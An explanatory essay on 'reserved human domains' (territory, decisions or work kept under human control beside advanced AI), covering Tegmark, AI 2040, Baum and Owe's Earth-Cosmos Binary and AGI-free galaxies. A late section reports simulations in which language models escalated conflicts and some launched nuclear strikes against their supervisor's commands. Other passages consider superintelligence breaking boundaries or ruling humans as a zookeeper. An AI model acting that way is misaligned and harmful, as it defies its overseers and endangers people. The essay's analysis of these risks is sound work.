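# Reserved human domains alongside advanced AI

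## What a reserved human domain is

A reserved human domain is a territory, a class of decisions or a kind of work that only humans may control, under a rule meant to be permanent, while advanced AI operates everywhere else. The idea is part of the debate about what should happen to people once machines do most things better than they do. Some writers in that debate want to stop such machines from being built, while others expect them to arrive and look for something that humans could keep. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) included "human-only zones" in one of the twelve futures he describes in *Life 3.0*.

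Three invented examples show how much reserved human domains can vary. An island of forty thousand people bans any AI system that could manage a farm, a clinic or a council, and inspectors at the ferry port open crates to enforce the ban. On the mainland, twenty minutes away, machines run nearly everything. In one country, the law lets only a human find a defendant guilty or pass sentence, although the police, prisons and lawyers all rely on AI. In another, only a human may work as a midwife, and a hospital that lets a machine deliver a baby loses its licence, even if the machine has a better safety record than human midwives.

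The island reserves a place, the court a class of decisions, and the midwives a kind of work. All of them meet four conditions:

- AI does not run the domain. It may not govern the territory, make the decision or do the work.
- Humans govern it, and can change how people live or work inside.
- The rule is permanent in intention. It has no expiry date, and it does not lapse when AI becomes good enough.
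- Advanced AI operates outside.

Lawmakers can intend a reserved domain to be permanent, but they can't guarantee it, since a parliament can repeal almost any statute. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law without ruling out repeal.

The boundary of a reserved domain is the rule or physical line that limits what AI may do or where it may act. The guardian is the state, group of states, or conceivably AI system that enforces the boundary. The outside economy is all the production and decision-making beyond the boundary, where AI faces fewer restrictions or none.

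### Advanced AI and competitive pressure

Advanced AI here means AI that does most or all economically and politically important tasks better than humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (coping with many kinds of task) and intelligence (being good at them), all at or above the level of top human performance. A chess program has intelligence but lacks generality. Because humans combine all three, a machine that also combined them could replace a whole worker and not just some of the worker's tasks. According to Aguirre, superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and replace entire companies or nations.

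A reserved human domain needs a reason for keeping humans that will still hold when machines can do the work. What machines do badly is a poor boundary because it keeps changing. In March 2025 Aguirre listed planning, continual learning and originality among the abilities that lagged. By late 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the research behind its own successors. Robots are less dependable than software, so machines will take longer to be able to do a midwife's job than a programmer's, but a rule reserving midwifery for humans will only begin to matter once they can.

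That day brings competitive pressure, because a person, firm or state gains by using AI where others hold back, and loses by holding back alone. Suppose two haulage firms serve the same town. If one replaces its dispatchers with AI and cuts its prices, the other has to do the same or lose its customers, whatever its owners think about AI. Aguirre describes this pressure on a larger scale, where companies chase a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year, and governments fear that a rival will get a decisive military advantage first. A boundary removes this pressure between the people inside it, because none of them can use AI, but the domain as a whole still exists alongside the outside economy.

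### Bans, oversight, abstention and zoos

Several other arrangements, such as a worldwide ban on advanced AI, resemble reserved human domains but are not. Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence everywhere, partly by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model, and thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. If the ban worked, there would be no advanced AI to reserve a domain from. The ban need not be permanent, because Aguirre leaves room for humanity to build more independent systems once it has learned how to do so safely.

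Two of Tegmark's futures count as bans. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them as a human-led surveillance state that forbids certain kinds of AI research, and a return to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. An Amish-like society could be a reserved human domain if it occupied a district amid machine-run cities, but not if it covered the whole planet. A ban must hold everywhere, but the people who enforce it only have to deal with other people and the weaker AI they already have. A reserved domain only has to hold along its boundary, though the neighbours it must hold against may be far more capable than anyone inside.

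Human oversight differs from a reserved domain because AI does the work and a person checks it. A hospital could run entirely this way and reserve nothing for humans. Aguirre's alternative to AGI, "Tool AI", relies on a demanding form of oversight. *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, proposes that humans stay centrally involved and keep the key decisions. Where a system does act by itself, its makers should offer a guarantee that gives the probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Oversight also tends to be provisional, because as a machine's errors become rare, its supervisor has less to do and someone eventually proposes cutting the job to save money. The chapter comes close to reserving decisions for humans when it names judicial matters and decisions about life and death as areas where automation may violate moral or legal principles.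 Its remedy is to apply and extend existing law, which could mean permanently excluding AI from these decisions or something much looser.

A delay differs from a domain even more clearly, because it has an end date. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a policy recommendation, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity puts off superintelligence until 2040.

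A family that keeps AI out of the house, or a restaurant that advertises its human cooks, is practicing private abstention. This is a preference that nobody else has to follow, and the restaurant's owner can drop it when business is bad. Nothing protects such choices from competitive pressure, which is the main reason anyone would want a rule instead.

A zoo is harder to tell apart from a domain, because the two may look much the same from inside the fence. In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful superintelligence keeps some humans around for roughly the reasons that people keep pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums. Tegmark adds that people design zoos to please visitors more than pandas, and he expects the humans' lives to be less fulfilling than they could be. Jerry Kaplan, who wrote *Humans Need Not Apply*, has likewise imagined humans living on a reserve, as chimpanzees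 do today. A chimpanzee reserve has land, food and wardens, but the chimpanzees have no say in where the fence runs.

A zoo does not become a reserved domain by being comfortable. In another of Tegmark's futures, a benevolent superintelligence divides the Earth into sectors to suit different tastes, including a "traditional" sector where people grow their own food without fear of famine. This sector is not a reserved domain, though a visitor might mistake it for the island with the ferry port, because the AI drew up the sectors, enforces universal rules in all of them, and carries out every punishment, even for breaches of local rules. Residents can choose a sector but not who runs it. The definition does allow for an AI that guards only the island's outer boundary and leaves the island's affairs to the islanders.

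### Four questions for any proposal

A complete proposal for a reserved human domain specifies what is excluded, who governs inside, who enforces the boundary, and who can end the arrangement. Proposals that sound complete often cover only some of these. Tegmark's proposal for human-only zones covers all four, and it shows how much a complete proposal can still concede.

The zones exclude machines with general intelligence at or above human level and technologically enhanced living things, including enhanced people. Life inside resembles life today, with less poverty and better medicine, and the residents govern. The zones came about when groups of residents banded together early on and forbade the sale of property there to non-humans.

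The neighboring superintelligent AIs have agreed to a system whose only rule is the protection of private property, and nobody else is strong enough to challenge them. The human-only boundary therefore depends on the restraint of the AIs it keeps out. Tegmark acknowledges this problem and asks why machines that need nothing from humans should keep respecting human property.

The AIs could end the zones by ceasing to respect the property rules, and the residents could do so by repealing the ban on land sales. Tegmark suggests that superintelligent persuaders could encourage residents to campaign for the repeal. The zones might also end without anyone deciding to end them. Tegmark reckons that if birth rates among educated, well-entertained people keep falling, humans could die out within a few millennia.

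*AI 2040* leaves the same questions unanswered. By 2036 its world consists of robot-filled industrial zones, dense tower complexes known as arcologies, and "historic and nature preserves" that cover the remaining 99% of the land. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether people live in these preserves or leave them, who maintains the buildings and paths, and who decides whose neighbourhood becomes a warehouse. Without answers, "preserve" is just a category of land use, and the land might contain a reserved human domain or no people at all.

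### What counts as AI-free

Deciding what a domain excludes takes the most work of the four questions. Suppose a farmer on the island buys an AI-produced weather forecast from a mainland company. Has AI entered the domain?

That depends on how the islanders rule, and they have at least three options. They could rule by capability, as Tegmark's zones do. The farmer may then have the forecasting model, because it is superb at one thing and useless for anything else, which puts it below the threshold of human-level general intelligence. But somebody must keep testing. A very general system can be presented as a narrow one, and a port inspector may have no way to find out what a sealed program can do.

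A simpler rule goes by origin and bars anything that AI made. This also shuts out medicines, seeds, spare parts and textbooks, because AI will have helped make almost everything that the outside economy produces. Few people would choose to live under such a rule for long, so the domain could fail even if no one attacked it.

The islanders could also choose technologies that keep them independent. Tegmark's residents occasionally adopt useful technologies from outside, but only those they can understand and reproduce for themselves. Under this rule, the islanders could accept a vaccine recipe if they had a laboratory that could follow it, but not a forecast sent each morning from a mainland server. The farmer would lose some hay in a wet summer, but the island could carry on if the mainland company closed or raised its price. This rule is probably the best of the three, though it requires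 a good deal of technical education in a small population.

A permitted forecasting service can begin to recommend which field to cut and when to sell. If the farmer always complies, the farmer has nominal control (formal authority to decide) but not effective control (the practical ability to decide differently).

A town might have an elected human council and no AI inside its limits, while robots outside grow all its food, generate its power and leave deliveries at the edge of town. On paper, it meets all four conditions, but the council can't decide what happens if the deliveries stop. Counting the town as a reserved human domain means accepting that a domain can govern itself only as long as its supplier allows it. If self-sufficiency were required, the residents would lose most of what the outside economy could give them, and many would have to go back to farming. A sensible compromise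 is to count the town and name the supplier among those who can end the arrangement. The residents have very little leverage, meaning something they can withhold that others need. That lack is central to the worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people without any sudden takeover.

### Who counts as human

Tegmark describes human-only zones that exclude enhanced people. He also notes that many people already have eyeglasses, hearing aids, pacemakers or artificial limbs, and he treats the merging of human and machine as a spectrum. A rule excluding enhanced people therefore has to specify how much enhancement is too much.

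Suppose two judges in the human-only court have the same model of brain implant. One uses it to restore her memory after a stroke. The other has turned his up until he can recall every precedent in the law reports. If the court bars all implants, it removes the first judge for having had medical treatment. If it allows repair but forbids enhancement, it has to set an official range for normal memory, have a doctor measure each judge's, and regularly inspect what happens inside judges' heads. If it allows every implant, judges without one soon look slow, and they face renewed competitive pressure to get one. And if an implant consults an AI outside the building, the court has a machine judge acting through a human.

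This last possibility suggests the least bad ruling, which is to decide by where a judge's thinking happens, regardless of how good it is. The court would forbid any implant that runs advanced AI or connects to it, and both judges could then stay. The court would still need inspectors who can tell what a device does, and it would have to accept that some judges think much better than others.

An uploaded mind, a software copy of a person's brain that runs on a computer, is the hardest case. Nobody can make one yet. Tegmark reports that most AI researchers expect human-level AI to be built another way first, though a superintelligence might later work out how to make uploads. He places uploads at the far end of the same spectrum, where only software remains of the human.

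If uploads count as human, the legal boundary may not work in practice, because software can copy itself. One licensed midwife could become ten thousand, each in a robot body, and a political faction could outvote the rest of the island overnight by copying itself. A minority of researchers guess that the first human-level AI will be an upload. If so, the same being would be both a human the rule protects and an AI it excludes.

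If uploads do not count as human, a dying islander who uploads loses their home, vote and trade at once, and their relatives gain a strong motive to campaign against the boundary. Tegmark expects this kind of pressure, and supposes that even die-hard opponents of the technology might sell land to save a sick child or to gain immortality. The island could let uploads stay as guests, without votes or licences. That would keep families together, but a place that exists so that people can govern themselves would then have a growing number of residents who are not allowed to.

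## Proposals to reserve territory, and the arguments for them

Writers have proposed reserving a few districts, most of the Earth's land, the whole planet, the Solar System, and entire galaxies. The smaller proposals must account for people who already own and use the land. The larger ones meet less resistance because nobody lives in most of the space they cover. Their supporters have mainly argued that a reserve would be right and have said much less about how to get one.

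### Land on Earth

Tegmark's human-only zones, which depend on a ban on selling land to non-humans, are the smallest of these designs. *AI 2040* instead confines the machines. Each of its industrial zones has a giant strip mine and a city-sized factory, and its arcologies are not subject to any existing city's zoning rules. In the preserves, according to a passage quoted in *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, Yosemite, Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025, with more tourists.

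In the Plan A scenario, governments agree to confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Uncontrolled AI-driven growth could start another arms race. If the United States and China began with economies of equal size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. Somebody might also use the technology that cures cancer to make biological weapons. A secondary benefit of the zones is that they keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

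That agreement does not keep AI out of the preserves. The plan makes its AIs available to everyone in the world, so a Parisian could have a system as able as a top human genius manage her accounts, handle her lawsuit and choose her candidate. She may not have a job either. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* has only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. People live on a "citizen's dividend", which, according to Astral Codex Ten, rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The preserves therefore protect how human places look, and it would take another rule to determine whether humans run them.

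*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks how 99% of the world could become preserve within about a decade, when nature reserves cover about 18% today. One possibility is that people drift away to the arcologies because no economic activity remains where they live. Roofs would then fall in, paths would disappear, and whatever grew back might be of little use to anyone. The other possibility is that somebody negotiates people's removal, a project on the scale of the US-China deal itself that no existing organisation could run. In the scenario, one family member receives a huge sum for land inside an industrial zone, and the post asks what happens to the neighbour who refuses the money. The post expects that if the choice is left to the market, the wealthiest communities will end up conserved, along with their preferred version of history.

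Mass abandonment looks unlikely if the dividend is close to what the scenario supposes, because someone with $1.6 million a year can stay in Paris even without a local economy. Maintenance is a harder problem. One commenter suggests "more AI", but according to the post, AI probably couldn't learn the work, because local people have never written down much of the knowledge needed to look after old places, and many of them resist outsiders. If robots could do it, residents would depend on AI to maintain their own streets.

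Other commenters doubt that anyone would have to leave. One expects AI to need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably far less, so land would not be scarce. Another thinks "preserve" describes towns where zoning already limits building. Under this reading, no one is evicted, but the preserves have little more protection than current planning law provides, and the scenario's arcologies are built where planning law can't stop them.

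The post also objects that nobody has said what the preserves are for. Possible purposes include tourism, clean air, the existence of a place for its own sake, and the option of using it later, and these could require different rules. Preserving Paris for tourists would require more hotels and transport, which would change the city they came to see, while preserving it for Parisians might mean limiting the number of tourists.

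### Earth for humans, space for everything else

In *Robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec reserves the whole of Earth for regular humans to pursue their goals, while AIs and enhanced humans pursue theirs away from the planet. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) lists the book among the forerunners of its own proposal. *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* (Blair) describes those who leave, whom Moravec called "Exes", as post-biological humans with super-minds who live in space in bodies such as giant robotic bushes.

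Moravec had already imagined how this arrangement might fail. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's collection of predictions, he described a hypothetical company that goes out of business and leaves its robotic research division unsupervised in space. The division becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that plunders all the local materials to make machines, and the pampered, retired humans on Earth have a serious problem. Every design on this scale has to address whether powerful machines would leave Earth alone.

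Novelists have imagined either humans or AIs keeping the Earth. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), biological and enhanced humans keep it, while disembodied minds live in simulations run on hardware across the Solar System. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), AIs occupy the Earth and the inner planets, and humans have to move outwards.

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, proposes that humanity pledge to give everyone now alive a permanent home by reserving the Earth or the Solar System for humans only. The pledge would leave open what happens in the rest of the universe, which might fill with digital people, posthumans or something stranger once humans had thought carefully about which would be best.

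Baum and Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, give the fullest version. They imagine a genie that will grant one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, but can't do its own moral reasoning, so humans have to tell it what to aim for. Humans could wish for "radical optimization", an extreme rearrangement of matter to make it as good as possible by some standard. The genie might turn a planet into one vast mind that experiences well-being. It would probably also take humans apart, because they did not evolve to be the best possible use of their atoms.

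The Earth-Cosmos Binary is their answer. It keeps Earth and some surrounding space for humans and other life from Earth, and gives the rest of the accessible cosmos over to radical optimization. Baum and Owe leave three variables open:

- where the boundary runs, which could be close to Earth or as far out as the edge of the Milky Way;
- what the outside is optimized for, such as happiness, biodiversity or a mixture;
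- what happens inside.

The last variable determines whether the result is a reserved human domain or a zoo. Baum and Owe define preservation as allowing humanity to change but not to go extinct, a standard that a well-kept zoo could meet.

Baum and Owe also describe several variants. In one, the machines working outwards from the boundary discover a better way to arrange matter, and so face the question humans faced, whether to let something superior replace them. Baum and Owe suggest the same solution. The machines leave the first ring as it is and apply the new method only farther out, which makes an Earth-Cosmos Ternary, and they could repeat this without end. In a "pienary", competing human factions each optimize their own slice of the cosmos, and the slices need not be equal. "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese" adds reserves around any inhabited planets the machines come across, like the holes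 in a Swiss cheese. Some versions also let aliens' values guide the optimization, on the grounds that preferring values because they come from Earth is itself a bias.

### Whole galaxies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a much larger reserve in *Superintelligence* (2014). Baum and Owe report that he considered having AI turn almost the entire accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while humans and other life from Earth kept the Milky Way.

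*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a more recent online post, proposes giving each person now alive the choice to live in a different galaxy where AGI is banned forever, apart from whatever AI enforces the ban. "Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast, and the post argues that anyone who starts this process should make sure people have that choice. Settlers would wake on a planet as much like the Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions adjusted to work without the many people who stayed behind.

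Nothing outside the reserved galaxy can be allowed to affect it, and its residents probably shouldn't be able to see what happened elsewhere. One way to arrange this is to pick a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe hides all other intelligent activity, and to keep the settlers frozen until the galaxy is ready. AI must not influence anyone's decision to go. Ideally, the offer would go to each person as they were before AGI existed.

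The post then considers changes to almost every part of this plan. The ban could last a century or a millennium. People could split into two copies, one going and one staying. The settlers could take along a starter pack of technologies or better textbooks, or AI could make death optional for them. Many such galaxies could also exist, with different rules. The post expresses caution about the extras, because each would move human life away from the course it would have taken without AI.

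### Giving each side nearly everything

Baum and Owe build their main argument on a conflict between two moral views, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. On one view, humans and other life on Earth should continue even if something better could take their place.
2. On the other, anyone who can turn matter into something morally better should do so, even if humans are in the way.
3. Both views have real force, so a good plan should give weight to each.
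4. What the first view wants to keep is on or near the Earth, and nearly all the matter that the second could use is somewhere else.
5. Dividing the cosmos therefore gives both views most of what they want.

The fourth step is arithmetic. Baum and Owe cite estimates of 100 billion to 1 trillion stars in the Milky Way and the same range for the number of galaxies in the universe. That makes between 10²² and 10²⁴ stars if the Milky Way is typical. *Sanctuary for Humans* uses the top of this range when it calls one star system a small sacrifice out of a possible septillion (10²⁴).

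Those figures cover the whole universe, but a reserve deprives the optimizers only of what they could have reached. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* estimates that about 80 billion galaxies are reachable, or around ten for each person alive. The table shows how much the optimizers would lose to a reserve under that estimate and under two more pessimistic assumptions about how far machines can travel.

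| What machines can reach | Share lost by reserving one star | Share lost by reserving one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way only | 1 in 10¹¹ to 1 in 10¹² | All of it |
| 1 billion galaxies | 1 in 10²⁰ to 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1 billion |
| 80 billion galaxies | 1 in 8 × 10²¹ to 1 in 8 × 10²² | 1 in 80 billion |

In every row of the table, reserving the Solar System gives up almost none of the available resources. Bostrom's plan to reserve the Milky Way also gives up very little if travel between galaxies is possible, but if it isn't, the plan leaves the machines nothing to optimize. The machines would start in the Milky Way, and the nearest other large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. They would therefore have to wait at least 2.5 million years to begin work there, which is a short delay for a project lasting billions of years.

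Humans would also lose little, judging by what they have done in space so far, since only five probes are on their way out of the Solar System. Baum and Owe accept that the division might limit future space missions and astronomy, and that life from Earth would lose the chance to spread.

A committed optimizer can object that reserving even these tiny fractions of the cosmos would give up an enormous number of lives. *Sanctuary for Humans* provides the basis for this objection in an appendix on digital people. If a person in a virtual world matters as much as one in a body but needs fewer resources, and a universe with more good lives is better, then a virtual future could be thousands or millions of times better than a biological one. The space and energy that support 8 billion people on Earth could then support between 8 trillion and 8 quadrillion equally happy digital people.

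Baum and Owe admit that they can't definitively reject this objection, but reply that the Earth-Cosmos Binary might be the best outcome even for someone who only wants to maximize value. If leaving a place as it is has some finite value of its own, that value could be greater than the gain from optimizing Earth, which is full of life, but less than the gain from optimizing dead planets. The reply is coherent, but it gives no reason to think that preserving Earth is worth more than 8 quadrillion lives. Someone who wants to maximize total value will probably accept a reserve only if it brings some other benefit, such as peace, insurance or a better decision about everything else.

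A reserve for humans can also look like favouritism. Baum and Owe find the case against favouring a species for its own sake "absolutely compelling", and they reserve the Earth for all its life. They add that someone with no special concern for humans could still be troubled by the idea of killing everything alive today to make room for something better. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* goes further, arguing that each existing person has projects, traditions and ways of thinking that could keep growing without end, and that people should agree to respect these much more than the projects of people who might exist instead.

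Basing a reserve on respect for people who already exist answers the charge of favouritism towards a species, but it doesn't justify keeping the reserve open forever. The reserve could close once the last of those people had died or chosen to leave. Future human generations, like the digital people, are only possible people now, so keeping the reserve open for them requires a separate belief that human life or the Earth's living world is worth continuing.

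The compromise also has opponents on the other side. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even where nothing lives, and would see rebuilding nearly every planet in reach as a defeat. Baum and Owe doubt that the natural state of a dead planet is worth more than what could replace it. They may be right, but their compromise is between people who love the Earth and people who want to improve the universe, and it leaves out anyone who wants the universe left alone.

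They also set aside one problem as too technical to settle. If there is any chance that the future contains infinite value, adding or losing a finite amount doesn't change the total, and standard ways of adding up value can't distinguish the Earth-Cosmos Binary from its rivals. This problem affects every theory that sums value across space and time, so it isn't a reason to reject a reserve in particular.

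### Avoiding a war over the future

The political argument is that dividing the cosmos among factions could keep the peace without anyone having to be persuaded about ethics. It assumes that people will disagree about what to do with extremely powerful technology, that some will care enough to fight, and that a war could destroy civilization and leave both sides with nothing. Baum and Owe cite an estimate of 13,400 nuclear weapons in the world. A division could work if every faction prefers a guaranteed part of the cosmos to a gamble on winning all of it.

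Baum and Owe think a reserve could help avoid two kinds of war. Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2005), expected people to fight over whether to build advanced AI at all. James Miller, in *Singularity Rising* (2012), considered war between groups that each want to build it on their own terms. In the first case, a reserve would let the builders go ahead without threatening everyone else. In the second, it might suit rival developers, since many seem to care about preserving humans and some want radical optimization.

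People who oppose building superintelligence often do so because they expect it to kill them. Promising them a reserve will only reassure them if they believe the developers can make the superintelligence keep that promise. The argument for offering a reserve therefore works better for groups that trust the technology but disagree about its purpose.

Groups with reserved territory still have to divide up what lies outside it. The epilogue to *AI 2040* hands out claims to galaxies and lets people trade them for assets on Earth, so the wealthy end up controlling much of space. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that this inequality would extend to lifespans, because a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and whoever owns them could live about a thousand times longer. The post also argues that if people expect the division to be final, they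 will grab whatever they can beforehand and fight anything that might delay them, including safety measures.

The post compares the plan with Russia's voucher privatization in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes either banning the sale of cosmic shares or allocating only the nearest thousand light-years now and leaving each further shell for a later process. Someone who chooses a quiet life on a reserved Earth has little immediate use for a galaxy and good reason to sell it, but their descendants would then have only the Earth.

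Those descendants raise a harder problem for an argument that depends on agreement. Baum and Owe value political compromise partly because it forces nobody to accept something they object to. But they concede that a just process should also consider everyone the decision affects, most of whom do not exist yet and could at best be represented by proxies.

Each current human may choose whether to live in the AGI-free galaxy, but a girl born there three generations later gets no such choice. If she falls ill, she can't travel to where a cure exists, and if the isolation works as planned, she never learns that there is one. Nobody chooses where they are born, and the usual remedy is to let people leave when they grow up. A reserve on Earth could do that if the rules outside allowed it. The young may then leave, as many parents fear in the benevolent dictatorship that Tegmark describes, where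 children can move to other sectors. People can't leave a galaxy that is beyond the sight of all the others, so only a time limit on the ban would give later generations a choice.

Isolation also prevents outsiders from stopping residents who harm each other. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* explicitly rules out any outside intervention, even if people in the galaxy turn fascist, run a vast torturing operation or are about to kill themselves with an engineered disease. The post considers letting AIs act as wardens of a democratic system, but raises the question of what they should do if the residents want to change the system.

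A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* makes a similar objection to giving everyone their own share of the universe. If 0.1% of people want something to exist, they can make it in their share even if 95% strongly want it not to exist. The commenter's example is torturing copies of a hated politician. Another commenter replies that some general laws should apply everywhere.

General laws seem the better answer, though enforcing them would undo part of the design. A ban on torture would take little freedom from most residents, but outsiders would have to watch for violations and intervene, so a more powerful neighbour would again be monitoring the residents. Without such a ban, peace depends on outsiders tolerating cruelty they know about and could stop. If outsiders couldn't see into the galaxy, they wouldn't know about the cruelty, but the victims would be no better off.

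### Insurance against a mistake

A reserve can also act as insurance. Whoever decides the future of the cosmos might choose the wrong values, or the machines might misinterpret the right ones. In an example that Baum and Owe borrow, people ask an AI to maximize happiness and it fills the cosmos with smiley faces, which may be worth nothing. Current life on Earth already has value, and at least that value would remain if the reserve survived such a mistake.

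Baum and Owe acknowledge in a footnote that some failures could break the boundary too. Reserving the Earth protects humanity if people choose bad values and the machines carry them out faithfully, because the machines will also follow the instruction to leave the Earth alone. It is less reliable if the machines misinterpret instructions, because they may misinterpret that one as well. If the optimization and the boundary each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, humanity has a 1% chance of losing everything. If one system handles both and they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with no reserve.

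*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* uses this weakness as a test. It argues that protecting the galaxy is a difficult, precise task lasting trillions of years, and that it demands far more of an AI than behaving nicely in familiar situations or writing good essays on ethics. Anyone who thinks it would go well to let Anthropic's Claude improve itself and rule forever should therefore expect it to manage this task too, and anyone who doubts that it could look after one galaxy has a reason to doubt the whole plan.

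The post expects the test to fail. It puts the chance of humanity getting such a future at under 1%, and agrees with critics that merely aiming for an AGI-free galaxy would do little to make it happen. It also says that if a self-improving AI went well, people would probably have better options than moving there. The proposal's main use is to make people think concretely about what they are asking of the machines, and to get developers to reject the idea that anything sufficiently clever or happy may replace humanity.

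Another objection is that humans and their successors might do better together. Radically optimized beings could help solve problems on Earth, while humans might provide some service in return, or at least be enjoyable as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe are sceptical. They suggest that beings that enjoyed humans as pets might enjoy the Earth even more as a wildlife preserve, and that it is hard to preserve life on Earth without preserving the Earth around it. They would accept a somewhat blurry boundary that allowed some help.

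Mixing humans and machines everywhere would also remove the insurance that a reserve provides, because a mistake could then affect every place. This is a reason to keep one place separate, but not to stop people from living among the machines elsewhere if they want to, provided that the reserve doesn't depend on them.

### Clearer thinking once survival is safe

*Sanctuary for Humans* argues that reserving territory for humans would help them make a better decision about what fills the universe. Humans will probably make that decision if AI safety succeeds. One of the stranger futures might be much better than one full of biological humans, but people are unlikely to judge it fairly because they have a strong incentive to adopt whatever values let them survive. As the essay puts it, "It's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." Some of those in charge might also be eager to do without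 humans for no good reason, which would make everyone else suspicious of the whole subject. A firm promise of sanctuary would remove much of this pressure. Since the decision covers nearly everything in reach, even a slightly better one would be worth more than the one star system set aside for humans.

The optimizer's complaint supports this argument, because the more that is at stake outside the sanctuary, the more it is worth giving up for a sound decision. The argument also explains why the sanctuary has to be promised before the discussion begins. If people were unsure of getting it until the end, they would be arguing for their lives throughout.

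However, the promise covers only people alive now, and self-preservation is only one source of bias. Parents want their children to have children, and many people want their language, religion or country to continue. A pledge to keep the Earth for humans forever would help reduce the bias from those attachments too, but it would decide part of the question before people had thought it through. People who later concluded that the Earth should also change would have to break the pledge.

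Commenters on the essay expect less of the deliberation itself. One asks how to hand most of a galaxy's resources to someone who believes the stars are fake, and predicts that many people given control of their own minds would damage them. Another replies that people should have a say at first and full control later, with help to become smarter and almost unlimited time. The first commenter answers that this replaces the question of what to do with the universe with how to upgrade people until they can decide. Baum and Owe discuss postponing the decision while humans, or an AI acting as a kind of nanny, think it over, but they note that philosophers have studied ethics for millennia without reaching a consensus. People with a safe home might be more honest about the choice and still be no closer to agreeing on it.

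The more kinds of reserve there are, the fewer people remain to deliberate together. A commenter on *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* imagines humanity splitting into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person can stand, and fears the loss of "the unity of humanity". The commenter wants a buffer for people who would rather not deal with AI, somewhere between perfect isolation and being dragged into the future. The proposal partly shares this concern. It says that people need others around them to think and value well, and it expects many to move to the same galaxy. But its settlers can't see or influence anything outside, so although they would be safe enough to think clearly about the rest of the universe, they would have no further say in it.

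## Decisions reserved for humans

A law can also reserve decisions for humans without reserving any territory for them. AI may then operate everywhere, even in the office of the person who decides, but certain decisions, such as a guilty verdict in the human-only court, have no force until a human makes them.

A rule that reserves decisions for humans can be enforced without fences or port inspectors, but it is hard to distinguish a judge who has decided a case from one who has signed a machine's decision, and the rule depends on that distinction.

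### Reasons for reserving a decision

Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), a report on the United Nations talks about autonomous weapons, states the argument from accountability in its title. A court can jail a general and voters can remove a mayor, but neither penalty means anything to software. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a law could make owners responsible for their machines, as they already are for their dogs. It can also backfire if a human is included only so that someone can be punished, while the machine still makes the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

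Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. A law professor in the public gallery may know the correct sentence better than the judge does, but can't pass it because nobody gave the professor that authority. Nobody has given it to a machine either, but a parliament that can appoint judges could presumably appoint a program. Reserving the decision for humans therefore requires a further reason. One possible reason is that those who make laws and judge others under them should have to live under them too.

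The value of self-rule is another reason to reserve decisions for humans, and it holds even if the machine is wise and kind. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and ends up managing everyone's life, as a court-appointed conservator manages the affairs of an adult who is unable to. People can then either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the AGI. Krook holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and compares contented people under such a system to the "happy slaves" whom American slave-owners cited in defence of slavery.

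The claim that handing over decisions diminishes people is too strong as a general rule, since passengers let a pilot do the flying and don't feel diminished. It is more convincing for decisions that set the course of a life or a country, and for the loss of nearly all decisions at once. Krook adds that people lose the skill of deciding when they stop practising it, which would make the handover hard to reverse.

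People may want to reserve irreversible decisions for humans, whatever they think about self-rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one study, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. Those models are now old, and a model may act differently in a game than in a real crisis. Humans have also come close to disaster. But someone who trusts neither humans nor machines can require both to agree to a launch, so that a machine may object to one but never start one.

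### Nominal and effective control

A person has nominal control over a decision if they have the formal authority to make it but lack the understanding, time or independence to decide differently. They have effective control if they can in practice understand the choice, decide differently and have their decision carried out. Nominal control is enough if the aim is to have someone to blame, but the other reasons for reserving a decision all require effective control.

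Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Can the person understand the options, including the ones that the machine did not recommend?
- Can they decide otherwise, and will other people and systems then act on that decision?
- Can they bear the cost of refusing?
- Can they take enough time?

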